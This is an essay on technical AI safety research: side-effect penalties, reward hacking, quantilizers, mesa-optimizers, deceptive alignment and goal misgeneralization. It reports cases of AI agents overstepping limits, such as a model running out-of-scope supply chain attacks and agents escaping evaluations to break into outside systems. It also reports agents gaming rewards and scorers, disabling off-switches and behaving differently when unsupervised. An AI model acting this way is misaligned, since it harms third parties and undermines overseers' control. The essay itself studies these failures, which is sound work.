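Most of these options supply knowledge that the agent can't safely gather. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an example to show how little knowledge might be enough. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs only a tiny bit of prior knowledge to see which is safer. The agents of 2016 lacked even that much knowledge and couldn't learn by reading.

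### Indifference to everything else

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for crossing a room by the direct route, which breaks a vase, and 0.9 for going around the vase, because it arrives later. The reward doesn't account for the damage, so the robot takes the direct route. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny gain like this. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a disruption is likely to spoil the arrangement.

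More experience doesn't solve the problem of side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes safe exploration as a learning problem and side effects as a problem of reward design. A robot that has finished learning and predicts perfectly that the vase will break still takes the direct route, because its reward doesn't penalize breaking the vase.

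### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested both problems on actual learning agents. The eight small games from DeepMind each have a visible reward and a hidden performance function. The agent moves around a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. In a typical game, it gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step.

In the side-effects game, a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box sideways and can still push it back. The reward does not depend on the box, but the hidden performance function subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. In the safe-exploration game, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. At every step the agent receives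 its distance from the nearest water, and it is supposed to keep that distance above zero even while learning.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each game. Rainbow extended the method DeepMind had used to train agents to play Atari games.

| Problem | The game | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A box blocks the shortest path to the goal | Both ignored whether they could move the box back |
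| Safe exploration | Water surrounds the path to the goal | Both learned the path, after entering the water more than 100 times |
| Safe interruptibility | One cell stops the agent half the time, and a button disables it | A2C learned to use the button, and Rainbow did not |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent |
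| Reward gaming | The reward has a loophole | Both exploited it |
| Self-modification | Whisky is worth 5 points and makes most later moves random | Rainbow drank it, and a variant of Rainbow learned not to |
| Distributional shift | A bridge over lava moves by one cell after training | Both did badly, sometimes running straight at the lava |
| Adversaries | A friend or an enemy hides the reward in one of two boxes | A2C did almost as well as possible, and Rainbow did worse against the enemy |

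The agents predictably did badly on a score they never saw. Leike and colleagues expected readers to find this unfair, and replied that real designers also leave things out, so a good agent should follow the spirit of its objective. They also suggested that this kind of failure deserved priority, because an agent gains reward by learning to cope with moving lava but not by correcting a faulty reward.

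Each agent received a grid of numbers, in which one number stood for the box. Nothing connected that number to real boxes or to owners who might want them back. A person who saw the same game as a picture of a warehouse might well guess that wedging the box into a corner was a bad idea. The games therefore tested agents without everyday knowledge. That was a fair model of the agents of 2017, but the results are a poor guide to agents that have such knowledge.

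### Penalties for changing the world

Instead of a separate penalty for each object, Amodei and colleagues suggested one for changing the environment in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state. The function $d$ measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike a ban, a penalty still allows necessary damage. For example, a robot can earn enough reward for making an omelette to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

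The simplest baseline is the starting state. If the robot loses 0.5 for each object changed from that state, it gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for the direct route and 0.9 for the detour, so it takes the detour and leaves the vase intact. But if a colleague then comes to take the vase home, the robot will lose 0.5 because the vase was there at the start, and it will finish with 0.4. If it can block the door, that will lower its reward by only 0.2 and leave it with 0.7, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to stop people from moving vases, which it didn't have before.

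Krakovna and colleagues tested this incentive in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent's only task was to reach a goal, and without a penalty it mostly left the dish alone. Two of the three penalties they tried with a starting-state baseline made it take the dish off the belt.

A better comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The colleague would have taken the vase anyway, so the robot is no longer penalized for the missing vase. However, it isn't always clear what doing nothing means. A robot that stops moving while it carries a heavy box may drop the box. The comparison can also work against an agent whose task is to prevent damage.

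Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break at step 5 of a 20-step episode. The robot earns 1 for lifting it off at step 4, and loses 0.05 for each step at which the world differs from how it would be if the robot had done nothing. Without the robot, the vase would be broken from step 5 onward, so if the robot keeps it intact, it loses $16 \times 0.05 = 0.8$ over steps 5 to 20 and finishes with 0.2. If it puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks at step 8, the world differs for only 3 steps, and the robot finishes with $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$. The robot therefore does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then destroying the vase. Krakovna and colleagues saw agents do this in their experiments and called it offsetting.

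The proposed solution was a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing its work. To catch delayed damage, the method also predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

This still misses some cases. Suppose a robot has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot receives a penalty when it opens the door, because the prediction includes a broken vase. Once the robot is outside, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so it receives no larger penalty for leaving the door open than for closing it. Krakovna and colleagues gave this example in 2020 and recommended going back to running the do-nothing comparison from the start of the episode, although that comparison had produced offsetting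 on the belt.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing an agent's influence over its surroundings. They noted that this influence can be measured in bits, using a quantity called empowerment. A robot that can either break a vase or leave it intact controls which of two outcomes occurs, so its empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Once the vase is broken, the robot has no choice left and its empowerment falls to 0 bits. A penalty on empowerment therefore gives the robot a reason to break the vase immediately. The measure also assigns only one bit to a button that cuts off power to a million houses.

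### Counting lost options

The other half of the penalty is the measure of change, $d$. One simple measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. After one vase breaks, it can't, and the penalty is already at its maximum, so ninety-nine more broken vases cost nothing extra. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, counts all the states that the agent could have reached and now can't:

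$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

$S$ is the set of all possible states. In the simplest version, $R(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$ and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the robot can stand in 10 places and the room has two vases, each either intact or broken. There are $10 \times 2 \times 2 = 40$ states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach 20 of them, and the measure is $20/40 = 0.5$. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach 30, and the measure is $30/40 = 0.75$. The penalty now grows with the damage, though the second vase adds only half as much as the first. In the box game, a penalty of this kind made the agent push the box sideways instead of into the corner.

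Relative reachability treats every state as equally important. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals instead. They called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). For each auxiliary goal $i$, let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the most reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action $a$ now and pursued the goal from then on. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

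$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|,$$

and the agent maximizes

$$R_{AUP}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s, a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}.$$

The denominator keeps the penalty on a sensible scale, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

To apply this to the vase, treat each route as a single action and choose three auxiliary goals with made-up values:

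| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Break the vase | Go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Reach the window | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Polish the floor | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |

Breaking the vase changes the values by a total of $8 + 0 + 2 = 10$, and going around changes them by $0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. The values for doing nothing add up to 20. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the experiments, the direct route is worth $1 - 0.67 \times 10/20 = 0.665$ and the detour is worth $0.9 - 0.67 \times 1/20 \approx 0.87$, so the robot goes around.

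Writing this table required someone to think of flowers, but Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and in one of their gridworlds as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect. They attributed this to correlations between goals. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and an agent stuck in a corner is badly placed for almost any goal, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals tends to preserve its ability to do what the designer really wanted.

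The penalty counts increases as well as decreases in the agent's ability to achieve goals, because a robot gains ability by avoiding being switched off, and Turner and colleagues wanted to penalize that. Their simplest version failed to do so in a game where the off-switch would end the episode unless the agent disabled it within two steps. With rewards discounted by a factor of $\gamma = 0.996$ per step, staying on forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$ points toward a goal of staying on. If the agent waits one step before disabling the switch, it can still get 249. The simplest version compared these two values, which gave a penalty of 1 instead of 250, so the agent disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues suggested looking several steps ahead to catch the full effect.

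Too much caution can also keep an agent from finishing its task. Most of the games ended when the agent reached the goal, and an agent can't achieve any auxiliary goals after the game ends. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the denominator it is divided by, so the agent gets $1 - \lambda$ for completing its task. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent does better by never finishing.

### Attempts in richer environments

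The gridworlds had dozens of states. Exact relative reachability requires a calculation for every pair of states, which becomes impossible in environments still much simpler than an office. In 2020 two groups tried approximations in larger games.

Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. They tested this in a puzzle where an agent collects coins and may trap boxes against the walls on the way. The exact method avoided all side effects with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. A neural network that estimated the values could handle three boxes, and reduced the side effects from 3 per episode to about 1. An agent that earned its extra reward only for keeping its actions reversible still trapped all three boxes, because it lost that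 reward anyway when it collected a coin, which was irreversible.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a set of games with billions of possible states. SafeLife uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building patterns or removing red cells. Its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs existing green patterns, which have no effect on its reward.

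The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal, because random goals over whole screens would have taken too long to learn. The agent then learned how well it could pursue this goal before training on its real task with the AUP penalty. Turner and colleagues compared it with an ordinary agent and with one that received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state.

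| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | AUP's reward, against the ordinary agent's | The simple penalty, against AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |
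| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |

AUP was most useful when the world changed by itself, where the simple penalty failed, but the simple penalty often prevented more damage when nothing else changed. The results are impressive for a method that had no information about which cells mattered, though 39 percent of the usual damage is still substantial. Turner and colleagues also evaluated most of their agents on the same levels they had trained on. AUP addressed side effects but not safe exploration, and they acknowledged that its agents could still make serious mistakes during training.

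### What pretraining changed

Pretrained language models are trained on text about broken vases, electric shocks and people who deleted the wrong files before they are used as agents. A current model will advise against putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet if asked. For dangers that people have written about, an agent no longer has to try an action to learn that it is harmful.

Pretraining text can't tell an agent everything about its situation, such as which folder on a particular computer holds the only copy of something, or who owns a server. An agent may have to explore to find out, and exploring can do damage. Developers also still use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, after pretraining. They usually run this training in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from everything else, which is very similar to Amodei and colleagues' suggestion of exploring in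 simulation. Pretraining itself resembles another of their suggestions, learning from human demonstrations, on a scale that they didn't discuss. The broad remedies for safe exploration have therefore held up better than the assumption that agents start with no knowledge.

Side-effect penalties applied less well to pretrained models. They suited an agent whose preferences all came from its reward, whereas a pretrained model has learned from human text, among other things, some tendency to act as a sensible person would. A user who asks it to tidy a hard drive may not need to tell it to keep the family photographs. The mathematics is also hard to apply to such a model, because nobody can list the states of a large software project, and a penalty based on comparison with doing nothing would penalize the changes a programmer asked for.

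Some of the structure of attainable utility preservation (AUP) survives in oversight research. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and penalizes actions whose scores differ greatly from those of a cautious default.

### Out-of-scope actions in 2026

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published evidence that removing an agent's ignorance isn't enough to make it safe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the test. AISI gave Astra a security exercise inside a simulation, before the model's public release and with its cyber safeguards switched off. Supply chain attacks put malicious code into software that other people use. Astra completed one on simulated software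 outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets outside that scope. The robot in the vase example broke the vase because nobody had thought to mention it, whereas Astra attacked these targets even though AISI had ruled them out in one sentence.

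Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The earlier models never asked. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model justified its actions by claiming that the attack wasn't dangerous or wasn't forbidden.

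An agent that didn't know the attack might be unacceptable would have had little reason to ask. But asking could also be a habit from training, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behavior. AISI said the main limitation of its results was that Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. If Astra correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, its claim that the attack was harmless was true. AISI still thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

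The newest model attacked most often, the opposite of what one would expect if more knowledge made models safer. However, completing such an attack takes skill, so GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it was less able to finish one.

Agents also affected real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during its own cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security reports that a configuration error had left a third-party testing environment connected to the open internet. OpenAI confirmed that month that its agents had left an internal evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI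 training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

Amodei and colleagues had worried about harm during the learning process, and these events support that concern. But their typical case was a learner that tries an action without understanding its consequences, like a robot that walks into a pond. Breaking into a computer system takes a long series of well-chosen steps, and random exploration would almost never produce such a series. The events also exposed a weakness in the remedy of practicing in simulation, which is safe only if the simulation is separate from the world. In Anthropic's case it wasn't.

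Ignorance may still have played a part in Anthropic's case. A model in a security exercise might reasonably assume that any system it can reach is part of the exercise. More pretraining on the dangers of hacking wouldn't correct that mistake about where it is, but a clearer description of the test or a properly closed network might. Neither would be enough for a model that asks for permission, notes that the answer is probably automated, and goes ahead.

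## The assumption that a system's goal is the objective its designers wrote

In 2016, a designer who wanted to know what a reinforcement learning agent was trying to do would usually look at its reward function. Both agendas of that year mostly did the same. Taylor and colleagues defined a system that "has goals" as one that is optimizing some objective function. Amodei and colleagues used the objective to sort their problems. If the designer writes the wrong objective, maximizing it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They expected any system with the right objective and perfect beliefs to behave correctly, so they attributed failures under the right objective to poor training data or a model too simple for its task.

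This assumption combines two claims. The first is that people often write objectives that a capable learner can satisfy in ways they never intended, and there is now a great deal of evidence for it. The second is that a system that has learned well from a correct objective will pursue that objective, but this fails even in some toy games.

### Where reward hacking comes from

In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat never finished the race. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* recounts that the boat looped endlessly in a harbor and repeatedly set itself on fire. OpenAI reported that the agent's scores were on average about 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

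DeepMind (2020) blamed this on reward shaping, which means giving small rewards along the way because the final goal is too distant to learn from. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based". The designer gives each position $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and the agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose a boat passes through positions worth 0, 10 and 20 and then returns to the start. If we ignore the discount $\gamma$, the full circle earns it $10 + 10 - 20 = 0$. Points for targets that keep reappearing don't cancel this way, so circling became the best policy.

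One could put the boat down to a careless designer. Amodei and colleagues thought that reward hacking had more general causes, and listed six.

A robot can check the state of the world only through its sensors, so its designer has to reward what it perceives. This is why the cleaning robot can gain by closing its eyes. A complicated system is also more likely to contain a bug that the agent can exploit. For example, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario. Some rewards depend on abstract concepts, such as whether a room looks tidy, which may take a neural network to judge. Neural networks give badly wrong answers to some unusual inputs, and an agent that maximizes the network's output is in effect searching for those inputs.

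The other three causes concern measures that stop working once an agent acts on them. A designer might notice that good cleaners use a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using bleach, and the robot might then pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Feedback can also distort an objective. If a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, which attracts more clicks, a brief burst of clicks can make one advertisement permanently dominant. Finally, some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with access to it can set its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. Amodei and colleagues were especially worried about this when a person supplies the reward, because the agent could then gain by coercing that person.

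"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests ten preliminary remedies for reward hacking. Capping the reward removes the incentive for extreme schemes, but a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still close its eyes and collect the capped amount. Combining several different rewards makes them harder to game, unless a single trick works on all of them. Designers could plant "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, though a capable agent might recognize them and do something less obvious. Designers could also train the reward function on examples in advance and then freeze it, so that the agent can't influence it. Preference training often works this way, with a reward learned from human judgments.

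### Goals about the world

A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its sensory input, so anything that produces the right input counts as success. Better sensors would only postpone the problem, because a more capable system could fool those too. Taylor and colleagues instead wanted a system that would rate fooling all its sensors at once as a failure, even if it knew how to do it.

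They sketched a method using a robot that has to put a sandwich in a room. The robot first learns a model of the world. A person then places a real sandwich in the room, and the designers record which state the robot believes the world is in. Call this state $G$. They also need a function $\varphi$ that reduces any state to a short list of numbers. The robot's goal is to reach a state $s$ that makes

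$$U(s) = -\lVert \varphi(s) - \varphi(G) \rVert$$

as high as possible, so it tries to get close to the state with the real sandwich.

The score depends on the choice of $\varphi$. Taylor and colleagues suggested choosing one that keeps whatever helps to predict future observations. A printed picture of a sandwich may look right from the camera's current position, but if the robot moved the camera, it would see the edge of the paper. The picture and a real sandwich therefore lead to different predictions, so $\varphi$ should place them far apart, and the picture should get a low score.

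But suppose the robot unplugs its camera and connects itself to a virtual world of its own making (a "delusion box" in the literature). Every future observation will match a real sandwich, so predicting observations doesn't distinguish the two cases. Taylor and colleagues proposed that $\varphi$ should also change slowly. One step before entering the virtual world, the robot could still have looked around and found no sandwich, so that earlier state is far from the real-sandwich state. If the distance is 10 and $\varphi$ can move by at most 1 per step, the robot is still at least 9 away after it plugs itself in. But a per-step limit would still let $\varphi$ drift the remaining distance over the next nine steps. Taylor and colleagues said the approach needed more work to formalize and study.

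Developers went on to build agents without solving this problem. For a coding agent, automatic tests play the role of the camera and the scale, and they can pass even if the program is useless. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. The requirements people state may differ from what they want. For example, someone who asks for a program that can "put and get values" may forget to say that it should keep the values after a crash. The conditions the developers assumed may also differ from those in the real world. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* defines reward hacking as a false acceptance in which optimization selects a program because one of these differences lets it score well. Because its developers have already built a simplified world, a coding agent doesn't have to build a false one, as an agent with a delusion box does.

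### Quantilizers

If people can't write a perfect objective, a system might do less damage by not maximizing it so hard. Taylor and colleagues called this mild optimization. In a simple version, the system accepts any plan that is good enough. Suppose it has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 percent chance of success. The first plan it considers might still be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, and that plan would pass the test.

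In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a different rule, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution $b$, which gives the probability of each action without optimization, such as how often human workers would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total probability under $b$ reaches $q$, and picks one of these at random in proportion to $b$. With $q = 0.01$, it chooses from the top 1 percent of actions, weighted by $b$.

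The appeal of this rule is a guarantee about costs that nobody has written down. Let $c(a) \geq 0$ be the unknown harm from action $a$. The quantilizer throws away everything except a fraction $q$ of the base probability and scales up the rest so that it adds to 1. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $p(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing $a$, then

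$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a b(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the harm from the base distribution.

Suppose human cleaners use 1,000 different cleaning plans equally often. One of them, pouring bleach down the drain, gets the highest score but does \$1,000 of damage. The others are harmless. Picking a plan as the cleaners do causes expected damage of \$1,000/1,000 = \$1. A system that maximizes the score always picks the bleach and causes \$1,000 of damage. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it chooses the bleach 1 percent of the time and causes expected damage of \$10. With $q = 0.01$ it picks from the top 10, and the expected damage is \$100. A smaller $q$ gives better scores but a weaker guarantee about expected damage.

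The guarantee depends on the base distribution, which Taylor and colleagues considered the main problem. An action drawn from the base has to be safe, and one drawn from its top 1 percent has to be likely to solve the task. Even the top 1 percent of random robot arm movements would almost never clean an office. The bound also weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step of a long task separately. With $q = 0.1$ and five steps, a harmful sequence can be $10^5$ (100,000) times as likely as under the base.

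Pretrained language models later supplied something similar to the base distribution that Taylor needed. They produce roughly what people would write, and some of that is competent work. The usual penalty in preference training keeps a model close to this base. If $\pi_0$ is the pretrained model, $r(y)$ is the score of output $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

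Like a quantilizer, this policy reweights a base distribution in favor of high scores, but it has no $1/q$ limit on how much more likely an output can become. Suppose the bleach plan scores 10 points more than the others and $\beta = 1$. Its weight is then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, against a total of 999 for the harmless plans, so the policy picks it about 96 percent of the time and causes expected damage of about \$957. The quantilizer's \$10 would stay the same however large the error in the score. A stronger penalty would reduce the damage, but to set it, the designer would have to know roughly how wrong the score could be.

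The comparison also fails because a quantilizer's guarantee depends on its base doing little harm on average. Pretrained models learn from text that includes fraud and malicious code, and nobody has shown that sampling from them is safe when they can act on a computer. Some developers have since dropped the penalty when training models to reason.

### Reward hacking in current systems

The claim that learners exploit faulty objectives has outlasted the agents it was based on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still warns, much as Amodei and colleagues did, that subtle errors in a specification can lead to unacceptable results if a system rigidly optimizes the literal wording. It proposes attacking specifications to find loopholes, as testers already do with finished systems.

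AI models now cheat often enough to interfere with measurements of their abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. In June 2026 it calculated this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways, each treating cheating differently, and did not consider the figures robust.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like a more serious case. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. This is close to what Taylor and colleagues had described, a learner that shifts its focus from the task to the mechanism that scores it. However, this account of the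 agents' motives is an interpretation of what they wrote and did.

None of this requires the agents' goals to match a reward function that somebody wrote. An agent that earned reward for solving security exercises might have learned to care about its score, about solving puzzles, or about getting into whatever system was in front of it. Any of these goals could have earned it the same reward in training.

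### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the fullest early account of how a trained system could end up with a goal of its own. It distinguished what training selects a system for from what the system itself aims at, if anything. It used "optimizer" only for a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap, which a person designed to keep water in a bottle, is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

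Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. The network it finds may be a collection of learned heuristics. But if planning helps with the task, gradient descent may find a network that plans, and such a network needs a standard for choosing between plans. Hubinger and colleagues called this network a mesa-optimizer and its standard the mesa-objective. The programmers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to produce good results during training.

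Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it receives

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ for reaching a door, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

During training, an agent that wanted

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ for reaching something red, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

would earn exactly as much. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. There the agent might skillfully find its way to a red object and ignore the door. Rewriting the reward wouldn't help, because the reward was correct.

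Hubinger and colleagues divided alignment in two. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the system's own objective match the training objective. Both 2016 agendas had focused mostly on outer alignment. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. A system might understand the training objective, have a different objective of its own, and behave well only to keep training from changing that objective. They described their analysis as speculative because they did not know under what conditions a network becomes an optimizer.

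### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers can't easily tell whether a network contains a search process. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, avoided the question by defining goals through behavior. In their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation can still do what its designers intended but competently does something else. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

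The 2022 DeepMind paper "Goal Misgeneralization" takes its main example from an agent that other researchers at the company had trained for a different purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In some training episodes a partner visits the spheres in the correct order, so the agent can learn the order by following the partner. Following earns no reward in itself.

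In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent avoided the obstacles, followed the partner from one wrong sphere to the next and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it could have detected the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They didn't count that as goal misgeneralization, since the agent had lost its ability to navigate. It also did less damage, because it lost no reward while standing still.

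In a smaller experiment, an agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy monsters on contact. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced the game without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

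A system can also change its own conditions by becoming more competent. Another agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more trees remained. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it could cut down nearly every tree, it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then calculated an answer. It also handled problems with one or three unknowns. But when they asked it for $6 + 2$, it first asked "What's 6?". All ten examples fit both the rule "ask for unknown values" and the rule "ask at least one question before answering".

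These experiments show that a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a system learns the intended goal. They are weak evidence of how often this failure occurs, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it. As DeepMind (2022) pointed out, nobody designed the sphere agent's failure, which makes it better evidence than the others. More varied training often prevented the failure. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned a platform game, CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training levels prevented this. But it is hard to know what to vary, because every training process holds countless things fixed. For example, an assistant trained before 2020 to book restaurants would have seen no examples from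 a pandemic.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and wrongly done the same for harmful ones. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which would mean the reward itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters disagreed with each other, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which kind of failure it was.

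### Whether DeepMind's framing already allowed for this

Ortega and Maini's 2018 scheme could include goals that arise in training, because it defined emergent problems as gaps between the design specification and the revealed specification. Shah and colleagues used the same three levels (ideal, design and revealed) and placed goal misgeneralization in this gap.

The specification category had room for goal misgeneralization, but that doesn't show that researchers predicted it, since the usual examples involved a badly chosen reward. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* summarized Ortega and Maini's category as a divergence between the intended goal and the behavior that a system reveals. That definition covers both a badly written objective and a system that learns a different goal from the one written, but the paper illustrated it with the vacuum that punctures its own bag. Goal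 misgeneralization also fits under DeepMind's robustness heading, because it appears when conditions change.

Whether a failure was classed as a robustness problem affected its priority. Leike and colleagues had given robustness problems lower priority because agents have an incentive to overcome them. But an agent has that incentive only if it is still learning or is trying to earn reward. The sphere agent had finished training, and it kept following the anti-expert despite the penalties.

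### What reward does to a learner

Alex Turner, whose work on side effects appears above, argued in a 2022 essay that researchers had misunderstood reward more generally. In the essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he described reward as something that shapes a system during training, and said that there was no general reason to expect the trained system to seek it. The simplest form of policy-gradient learning shows what he meant. After an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $R$, training changes the weights $\theta$ by

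$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes the action. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward only sets how far the weights move. An agent doesn't need any concept of reward for this to work.

This undercuts the story in Taylor's slides about the robot that makes sandwiches until it is powerful enough to seize the reward button. If the robot was rewarded in training only after it made a sandwich, then training strengthened whatever led it to make sandwiches. A much more intelligent version might understand that seizing the button would produce reward and still not want to do it, just as a person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasant and not want to take it.

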